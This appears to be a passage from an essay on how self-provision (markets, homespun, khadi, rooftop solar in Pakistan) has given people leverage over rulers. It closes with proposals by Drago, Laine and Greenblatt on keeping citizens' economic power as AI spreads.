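Sometimes a government lets people provide for themselves because it cannot provide for them. In the mid-1990s North Korea stopped delivering most of the grain rations that its towns depended on. The famine that followed killed between 600,000 and a million people, according to the estimate that Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who study the country's economy, favour. Farm families lived partly on what they grew in kitchen gardens of about 100 square metres. Other people cleared hillsides without permission, and many sold food, clothes or household goods in markets that at first had no legal basis. The government legalized many of these markets in 2003.

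The North Korean government also tried to regain control. In October 2005, after a better harvest, it banned private trade in grain and promised to restore the rations, but it did not have enough grain to do so, and the traders came back. In November 2009 it replaced the currency at a rate of 100 old won to one new won and limited how much cash each household could exchange. This wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared, goods disappeared from the markets, and there were reports of open anger. Within a few months the government let the markets operate again, and the prime minister reportedly apologized.

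That was a real concession, and the traders won it partly because so many other people, including officials' families, bought food from them. But the government also made money from the markets. In 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted 436 official markets and estimated that they brought the state about $57 million a year in fees and taxes. In surveys of refugees, Haggard and Noland found that the police were especially likely to arrest people who traded. Conditions in detention were so bad that the police could easily extract bribes by threatening to detain people.

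The state recovered much of its control over grain after January 2020, when it closed the border to keep out the coronavirus and cut off many of the imports that traders sold. It opened its own grain shops, and by early 2023 it was restricting private sales of rice and maize. Households still had their gardens, and markets still sold other goods.

Markets and private plots saved many lives in North Korea, but the country did not become freer. The markets and plots may have made it cheaper to rule, because the state no longer had to feed most of its people. The state kept spending on weapons and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, when many households were already buying food from private traders.

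### The Amish and the courts

The Amish have withdrawn from more of modern life than almost any other group in a rich country, and the United States mostly leaves them alone. They number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. They limit their use of technology, run their own schools and pay one another's medical bills. They still rely on selling furniture and farm produce to outsiders, and they pay income, sales and property taxes, including taxes for public schools that few of their children attend.

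The Amish reject social insurance because they believe the church should look after its members. When the government extended Social Security to self-employed farmers in 1955, some Amish farmers refused to pay. In 1961 tax officials confiscated three horses from Valentine Byler, a Pennsylvania farmer who owed $309, while he was ploughing. Newspapers across the country took his side. In the game between a citizen and a government, this seizure lost the government more than it gained, but only because the press was free to report it and politicians cared what voters thought. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of established religious groups that reject insurance and support their own dependants.

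Schooling caused a second conflict. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that a state could not force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade, which usually ends at about age 14. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits on principle. A committee led by a Lutheran minister organized the defence, and a Catholic lawyer argued the case. In 1982 the Court ruled that an Amish employer still had to pay Social Security tax for his workers, but in 1988 Congress exempted Amish employers and employees.

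The Amish therefore depend on people who vote, sue, run newspapers and sit in Congress, even though many Amish do none of these things. If everyone else withdrew as the Amish have, there would be fewer people to defend their exemptions. The exemptions also cost the government little, because the Amish are only about 0.1 percent of the population and give up their claim to benefits.

Other Americans gained something from *Yoder*, which lawyers have cited in many later cases about religious freedom and parents' rights. But the court said that people who reject modern values for personal or philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, could not claim the same protection. A family that leaves the grid because it distrusts the government and runs an open model at home resembles Thoreau more than the Amish. It would have to pay Social Security tax on its self-employment earnings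 unless they were very small.

### Rojava

Rojava, the Kurdish-led region of northeastern Syria that Garrido-Merchán uses as a case study, relied on its own army and the United States for protection rather than on courts. Kurdish parties took control in 2012, during the civil war, and set up local councils, police and schools. At its largest, the region held most of Syria's oil and much of its wheat, so it was far better supplied than any village with solar panels.

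Its army, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), was the main American partner on the ground against the Islamic State. The partnership lasted a decade, and the United States gave the SDF training and more than $1 billion, according to The Washington Institute's *After the SDF*. Turkey objected throughout because the SDF had ties to a Kurdish group that Turkey was fighting at home.

After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government in Damascus sought control of the whole country. In March 2025 the SDF agreed to merge into the state, but the two sides could not agree on how to do it. The SDF had around 100,000 fighters earlier in 2025, and in November it still held nearly all of Hasaka province and large parts of two others. The government attacked in January 2026. By 18 January the SDF had lost about 80 percent of the territory it had held at the start of the month,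 according to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

The United States did not intervene. Its envoy, Tom Barrack, said that the SDF's original purpose in fighting the Islamic State had "largely expired", Middle East Eye reported. The SDF's freedom, much like the Maroons', had depended on providing a service that a stronger power wanted. The United States could now get that service from the Syrian government, which it had begun to support.

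Many of the region's inhabitants also deserted it. Arab tribes in the south and east had long resented Kurdish-led rule, and they joined the government when it advanced. Among them was a militia that had belonged to the SDF. EUAA reports that local tribes and armed groups helped the army take Raqqa province on 17 January. The SDF needed these people and they had somewhere else to go, so they could credibly threaten to leave, but Rojava's leaders had not conceded enough to keep them.

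The SDF's remaining fighters could still bargain a little. A hurried agreement on 18 January would have required the SDF to give up its structure completely. By 30 January it had won somewhat better terms, under which its fighters would form four brigades of the national army. The army refused the SDF's women's units, though their members could join the police.

The government had meanwhile made concessions to Kurds, including those who had never lived under Rojava's administration. On 16 January, as its troops were advancing, President Ahmad al-Sharaa decreed that the state would protect Kurdish language and culture, and restored citizenship to Kurds who had lost it in the 1960s. The region's years of autonomy may have helped bring about the decree, or al-Sharaa may have wanted to weaken resistance to the offensive. *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*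 (Aldroubi, 2026) reported in August that Kurdish rights were not yet in the constitution, so a later decree could presumably take them away.

On 25 August the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced its dissolution as an independent force, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026). Observers disagree about how complete its merger with the Syrian state is. In *How far has the Kurdish-led group's integration into Syrian state gone?*, Sheikh Ali and Lin (2026) quote the director of a research centre in the region, who says that the two sides have largely settled border crossings, oil, weapons and senior appointments, and that the remaining work is mainly to absorb local offices and organizations.

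A new dispute soon arose over the schools. Rojava's administration had taught many children entirely in Kurdish, but the government decided to limit Kurdish-language teaching to three classes a week. Teachers and students protested, according to *Protests in Tel Tamr, Darbasiyah reject limits on Kurdish education* (2026) by ANHA, a news agency sympathetic to the former administration. Residents were still objecting three weeks later, ANHA reported in *Tel Tamr residents reject limits on Kurdish education, calls for constitutional recognition* (2026). They want the constitution to guarantee the education in Kurdish that they used to provide for themselves.

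## When producing for oneself put pressure on rulers

Rojava's leaders hoped to keep their schools and councils for good. American colonists in the 1760s made their own cloth as a temporary measure, so that they could stop buying British cloth until Parliament repealed a tax. After the repeal, they started buying it again.

### Homespun and the Stamp Act

The Stamp Act of 1765 taxed colonial newspapers, legal papers and playing cards from 1 November. The day before it took effect, some 200 New York merchants agreed to order no more British goods until Parliament repealed it, and merchants in Philadelphia and Boston soon did the same. Families promised to wear old clothes or *homespun*, cloth made at home. Some gave up eating lamb so that more sheep would live long enough to give wool.

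England's exports to the thirteen colonies fell 20 percent, from £2.25 million in 1764 to £1.80 million in 1766. A slump after the Seven Years' War had already begun to reduce them, so the boycott caused only part of the drop. Americans also owed British merchants more than £4 million and might not pay while the quarrel lasted. Barlow Trecothick, a London merchant who had grown up in Boston, led a committee that wrote to about thirty trading and manufacturing towns, and some two dozen petitions reached Parliament.

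The government already wanted to drop the tax. Lord Rockingham had replaced the prime minister who introduced it, and crowds in the colonies had frightened most of the stamp distributors into resigning. Rockingham did not want to appear to reward riots, and the merchants' losses gave him a respectable reason for repeal. Parliament repealed the act in March 1766 but declared at the same time that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever".

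A year later it put new duties on glass, lead, paint, paper and tea, and the colonists organized another boycott.

| England's exports to | 1768 | 1769 | 1770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | £483,000 | £75,000 | £476,000 |
| Pennsylvania | £432,000 | £200,000 | £135,000 |
| New England | £420,000 | £208,000 | £394,000 |
| Virginia and Maryland | £476,000 | £488,000 | £718,000 |
| All thirteen colonies | £2,157,000 | £1,336,000 | £1,926,000 |

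Exports fell by 38 percent in 1769, nearly twice as much as in the first boycott, but the colonists won less. Parliament repealed the duties in 1770, except the one on tea. The cabinet had decided on this in May 1769, before most of the losses, because taxing Britain's own manufactures made little sense. British merchants also lobbied less than before, since they were selling more in continental Europe. Virginians and Marylanders bought more British goods during the boycott than before it. New York's merchants, who had cut their orders most, gave up in July 1770, partly because they suspected merchants in other ports of cheating.

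Colonial women held dozens of spinning meetings, but the colonies could not come close to replacing British cloth. For a boycott they did not have to, because even a little home production makes a stock of goods last longer. If a family has *S* yards of cloth put by, uses *u* yards a year and makes *p*, its stock lasts

*S*/(*u* − *p*) years

A family that has 40 yards of cloth and uses 40 a year runs out after one year. If it makes 20 yards a year, it can last two years, and if it makes 30, it can last four. So a family that makes three quarters of what it needs can hold out four times as long as one that makes nothing, even though it is not self-sufficient.

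### Gandhi's khadi

From 1920 Gandhi urged Indians to spin cotton at home and wear only *khadi*, hand-spun and hand-woven cloth. The campaign was meant to give poor villagers work and to hurt the cotton mills of Lancashire, whose largest export market was India.

Britain exported about 3 billion yards of cotton cloth to India in 1913, about 1.3 billion in 1929 and less than 0.4 billion in 1931. About two thirds of this decline had happened by 1929, before volunteers picketed cloth shops across the country in 1930 and 1931. The pickets could have caused at most the remaining third, and the Depression and higher tariffs came at the same time. An earlier boycott in 1921 had also reduced imports, but they recovered soon after Gandhi called it off.

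Economic historians therefore usually give more weight to tariffs and rival producers. Before the First World War, importers of foreign cloth paid a duty of 3.5 percent, and Indian mills paid an equal tax on their own cloth. By late 1931 the duty was 25 percent on British cloth and over 31 percent on other foreign cloth, and the tax on Indian mills had been abolished. The colonial government had raised the duties mainly for revenue. Indian mills roughly doubled their output between 1913 and 1929, and Japanese mills undersold Lancashire. Khadi made up less than 1 percent of the cloth Indians used, so most people who gave up British cloth switched to factory cloth made outside Britain.

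Khadi was more useful as a way to organize. A khadi cap showed which side its wearer was on, and almost anyone could join in by spinning. But spinning regularly took a lot of work. In 1924 Congress, the main nationalist party, decided that members should pay their dues in yarn, 2,000 yards a month, but so few managed it that the party made the rule optional the next year.

Salt was easier to make than cloth. The law forbade Indians to make it without paying tax, so in 1930 anyone who boiled seawater for salt was defying the government. Officials jailed more than 60,000 people in that year's campaign. In March 1931 the viceroy, Lord Irwin, agreed to release most of them and to let people near the coast make salt for their own use. In return, Congress suspended the campaign and stopped using the boycott of British goods as a political weapon. The government kept the salt tax, and India did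 not become independent for another sixteen years. Irwin probably made these concessions more because of the full prisons and open defiance than because of Lancashire's unsold cloth, since the government in Delhi needed Indians' obedience more than Lancashire's profits.

### Peasants with land of their own

The anthropologist Eric Wolf thought that self-provision could also help people rebel. In *Peasant Wars of the Twentieth Century* (1969), a study of Mexico, Russia, China, Vietnam, Algeria and Cuba, Wolf argued that two groups of peasants were able to start a revolt. These were "middle peasants", who worked enough land of their own to feed a family, and peasants in remote areas that landlords did not control. Labourers who relied on a landlord for wages, food and a hut could immediately lose all three if they joined a revolt, while rich peasants benefited from the existing order.

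They had reasons to revolt as well as the means. Population growth and falling crop prices threatened their small farms, and their children brought back new ideas from jobs in the towns. Wolf thought that most of these farmers were trying to keep their old way of life and became revolutionaries because they could not. In the Mexican state of Morelos, Emiliano Zapata found followers in villages that were losing their fields to sugar estates. The labourers who lived on the estates mostly stayed out of the revolt.

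The sociologist Jeffery Paige's *Agrarian Revolution* (1975), which compared 135 export-farming sectors in 70 developing countries between 1948 and 1970, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Paige found that smallholders were cautious. They competed with one another, feared losing their land and tried to solve their problems alone. Revolutionary movements were more common among sharecroppers and migrant labourers, who had little to lose and often shared the same landlord. Landlords with little wealth apart from the land also had little to offer them in a compromise. Paige's example from Vietnam was the sharecroppers of the Mekong Delta.

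Theda Skocpol, a scholar of revolutions, suggested in a 1982 review that both could be right. In her view, people need some protection before they can defy a landlord, but it can come from an organization as well as from a family's own land. In China, the Communist army gave poor tenants the safety that middle peasants got from their farms. A household with solar panels and an open model could hold out like Wolf's peasants, but it may be as reluctant as Paige's to join with others.

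### Solar panels in Pakistan

In Pakistan, millions of people have recently reduced their dependence on an electricity provider that needs their money. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) estimates that households, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts of solar panels in the two years to June 2025, as much as the capacity of all the country's operating coal, gas and oil plants. By then, 7 million of Pakistan's 40 million households had panels. pv magazine (May 2026) reported an estimate of 51 gigawatts in operation.

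People had good reasons to buy solar panels. According to *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026), grid electricity became about 155 percent more expensive between 2021 and 2024, while the price of imported panels fell from $0.35 per watt in 2017 to about $0.08 in 2025. The grid was also unreliable. Geo News' *Pakistan's solar revolt* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency finding that the median firm had no grid power for about 45 hours a month. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks financing for household solar revolution* (2026) reports that Pakistan's climate minister told a United Nations climate conference in November 2026 about a villager, Karamat Ali, who had sold 12 buffaloes and cows to pay for panels.

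Few of these people left the grid completely, and many used the panels to run fans and air conditioners they could not otherwise afford. Jones and colleagues found that total electricity use rose by 21 percent in two years while grid generation fell by only 3 percent. Households bought 6 percent more power from the grid. Farms changed the most, replacing diesel pumps with solar ones and buying 38 percent less grid power.

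Even a small fall in sales hurts Pakistan's power companies, because the country has promised many power plants a fixed payment whether or not anyone uses their electricity. In 2024 these payments came to more than 2 trillion rupees (about $7 billion). *New power tariff to deter solar shift* (Rana, 2026) reports that the power minister puts fixed costs at 75 percent of the cost of power. At that share, if a unit (one kilowatt-hour) sells for 40 rupees, 30 of them cover fixed costs. When sales fall by 10 percent, each remaining unit has to cover 33.3 rupees of fixed costs, and the price rises to 43.3 rupees. The higher price makes solar more attractive, so sales may fall again.

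By the same calculation, the actual 3 percent fall in grid generation would raise prices by only about 2 percent. Solar therefore explains very little of the 155 percent increase; mostly, rising prices led people to buy panels. Solar probably cut revenue by a larger share than it cut sales, because the customers who could afford panels tended to pay the highest rates.

### What the power companies did

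The government has mostly responded by changing who pays for the grid, rather than by making it cheaper and more reliable. Under *net metering*, a household that sent a unit of solar power to the grid by day could take one back free at night. Officials estimated that this cost the power companies 101 billion rupees in the 2024 financial year (Bilal 2026, *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW*). In February 2026 the regulator, NEPRA, replaced net metering with *net billing*, under which a household buys power at the full retail price and sells it at a much lower one.

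A household that sends 300 units a month to the grid and takes 300 back used to pay nothing for the units it took. The Express Tribune reported in February that power companies might charge up to 50 rupees a unit and pay about 11. At those rates, the household would owe 15,000 rupees for the units it takes and earn 3,300 for those it sends, leaving a bill of 11,700 rupees, or about $42.

NEPRA at first applied the change to existing solar customers too. There was a public outcry, and two days later the prime minister ordered an appeal on behalf of these 466,000 customers, according to The Express Tribune's *PM orders NEPRA appeal to protect existing solar users* (2026). Ahmadani's *After PM’s orders, NEPRA grants 30-day protection to existing net-metering consumers* (2026) reported that within a week NEPRA had drafted an amendment to protect them. These customers keep the old terms until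 their contracts expire. In August NEPRA also told the power companies to connect applicants who had paid and completed the formalities before the change, according to Pakistan Tribune's *Net Billing vs Net Metering in Pakistan* (2026).

Other customers did worse. Dawn's *PM steps in after backlash on solar rules* reported that NEPRA approved 132 billion rupees in fixed charges on 28.5 million households the same day the prime minister stepped in. That averages about 4,600 rupees per household, and some of the smallest users faced increases of up to 75 percent. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay cite a government estimate that net metering had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto other customers by December 2024.

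Large factories got a better offer because the government feared losing them. According to Rana, the government planned in June to charge factories more if they kept a grid connection but hardly used it, and to cut the price per unit by one or two US cents for those that used more than half of their agreed capacity. A spokesman called the new tariff optional. The plan was a real concession because it would reward customers for staying, but the government intended to offer it to households only later.

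Electricity service has improved mainly where people improved it themselves. Daytime power cuts eased because solar panels met the demand, and the remaining cuts moved to the evening. LESCO, the power company in Lahore, left its average customer without power for about 50 hours in the 2025 financial year, and most other power companies also missed the regulator's targets by a wide margin.

Net billing may also push people further from the grid. Jones and colleagues put the cost of storing electricity in a battery at $65 per megawatt-hour, or about 18 rupees a unit. A household that stores a unit instead of selling it gives up 11 rupees but avoids paying 50 in the evening, so it gains 39 before the cost of storage. Under net metering it would have gained nothing. The main obstacle is the price of the battery. The Friday Times' *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026)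 reports that panel imports have slowed, from 16.9 gigawatts in 2025 to about 7.2 in the first seven months of 2026, though a new sales tax may also have contributed. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reported that on 5 December LESCO was moving solar users to net billing.

### Why boycotters got more than leavers

Pakistan's power companies needed their customers' money at least as badly as British merchants did in 1766. But millions of households bought solar panels separately, and nobody told the power companies what would bring them back. Only the 466,000 contract holders won a quick concession, because they jointly asked to keep their own contract terms. Their success did not help households without panels.

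The colonists could also promise to start buying again, which gave Parliament something to gain by giving in. In 1771 England's exports to them reached £4.2 million, more than three times the level of 1769. Karamat Ali cannot make such a promise, because the animals are gone and the panels will produce free electricity for 25 years whatever the power company does. People who have paid in advance for their independence are well protected, but they have less to offer in a negotiation. A reserve that can support a household for a year or two gives it more leverage than equipment that makes it unwilling ever to return.

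People can also put pressure on a ruler through somebody else, as when members of Parliament listened to merchants who sold cloth. The khadi campaign had organization and a demand, but Lancashire's losses could not force the colonial government in Delhi to meet it, partly because that government earned money from tariffs on Lancashire's cloth. It also helps to demand something the ruler can accept losing. Repealing one unenforceable tax was a far smaller loss to Britain than giving up India would have been.

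### What governments and AI companies still need

Boycotts of AI companies would have to work by withholding purchases. If a million households cancelled subscriptions that cost $240 a year, they would withhold $240 million a year. That could hurt a company that depends on subscriptions, but it would hurt a company that sells mostly to businesses much less. Schools, hospitals and town councils buy AI in larger amounts, and voters have some say over what they buy. An open model makes a threat to stop buying more believable, because a school that can already run one can keep using AI while it bargains.

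Governments still need taxes on people's work, but most employees cannot easily withhold them, because employers deduct income tax from their wages. Self-employed people can, but they risk prosecution. Families that provide for themselves also pay less tax, but the tax office will not see this as a protest unless many of them announce it together.

Data is a weaker form of leverage, because an AI company hardly needs any one person's messages. But a group of workshops with the only good recordings of a difficult repair might be able to sell them to a robot maker. Drago and Laine hope that such data will stay spread among many owners, though they admit that a breakthrough in robotics could make it worthless.

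Consent may give people more leverage, especially those who live near a planned data center. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Self-provision could help here as cisterns helped Brazilian voters. A town that badly needs a developer's tax payments will find it hard to refuse a project, while one with its own electricity and income can hold out for lower bills or a share of the profits, unless the national government takes the decision away from it.

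### Combining local AI with organization

Drago and Laine want to "diffuse" AI and "democratize" institutions at the same time. Diffusion includes cheap open models, computers to run them, and tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. Democratization includes faster courts and legislatures, limits on campaign money, AI systems that track lobbying, and perhaps a public fund that pays citizens a share of the profits from automated companies. They argue that better institutions will not last if people have no economic power, because the powerful will undermine the reforms.

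This division of labour fits the historical cases, since people with useful skills have something to withhold and people with working institutions can agree on a demand. The main weakness is timing. Drago and Laine expected people who work with AI to stay ahead of AI alone for at least a few years. They relied partly on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Those data implied that it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably do month-long software tasks. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete is now doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend Drago and Laine used.

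For the period after that, they propose that everyone have a personal AI agent that earns money for its owner. The government would tax the owner's income, not the agent's activity, so it would still depend on its citizens for revenue. But if a company could run the same agents without the owners, the government could tax the company instead, and the owners would have no leverage. Citizens would therefore need a law that reserves some of this income for them before that happens.

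Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that spreading AI through the economy is the best use of effort. Businesses already have huge incentives to do that, and local and open models will struggle to compete with big companies' models. Greenblatt also thinks that forcing companies to publish the weights of very capable models would be dangerous, because someone could use them to build biological weapons.

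Greenblatt would instead require AI companies to let outsiders customize their models in depth, including by further training. Independent firms would either check that the companies complied or hold the weights securely themselves. A tenants' union could then hire a specialist to turn a frontier model into an adviser that takes the tenants' side, and switch specialists if the work was poor. A separate safeguard would block uses such as weapons design, but the companies could not use their terms of service to control other uses.

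This solves the problem of weak models better than local AI does, because it gives people access to the best models the companies offer. But it leaves them dependent on those companies and on whoever enforces the rule. When the US government made Anthropic cut off Fable 5, an adviser built on that model would have stopped working. A union that also kept an open model on its own computer would have had a backup.

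Greenblatt believes that good AI advisers would mostly solve the problem if people had them early, while they still have power. A commenter on the post objected that an adviser cannot do much for a worker replaced by robots, who has nothing left to bargain with. Another asked what would happen if a citizen's adviser were much weaker than the government's. Both objections are serious. The first also applies to self-provision, because a model cannot make a ruler need people, though it can help them find out what the ruler needs from them and plan how to withhold it.

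Garrido-Merchán puts more weight on organization. In the federated design, local cooperatives manage their own affairs and send delegates, whom they can recall, to larger bodies. If a hundred villages each planned to spend $250,000 on computers, a federation could negotiate with suppliers over the combined $25 million. It could also agree on political demands. The design's rules for managing shared resources come largely from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied communities that managed such resources successfully. One of her conditions is that outside authorities recognize the members' right to organize, so even this design needs a government that will leave the cooperatives alone.

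In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private power companies did not expect to profit from connecting the rest. Farmers formed cooperatives, borrowed at low interest from the new federal Rural Electrification Administration and built their own lines. Some power companies then rushed to connect the most profitable farms before the cooperatives could. Farmers called these connections "spite lines". By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity. The cooperatives' national association, formed in 1942, still lobbies Congress for them. Villages that wanted to run the largest open models together could copy much of this, but they would probably need a lender as patient as the federal government was.
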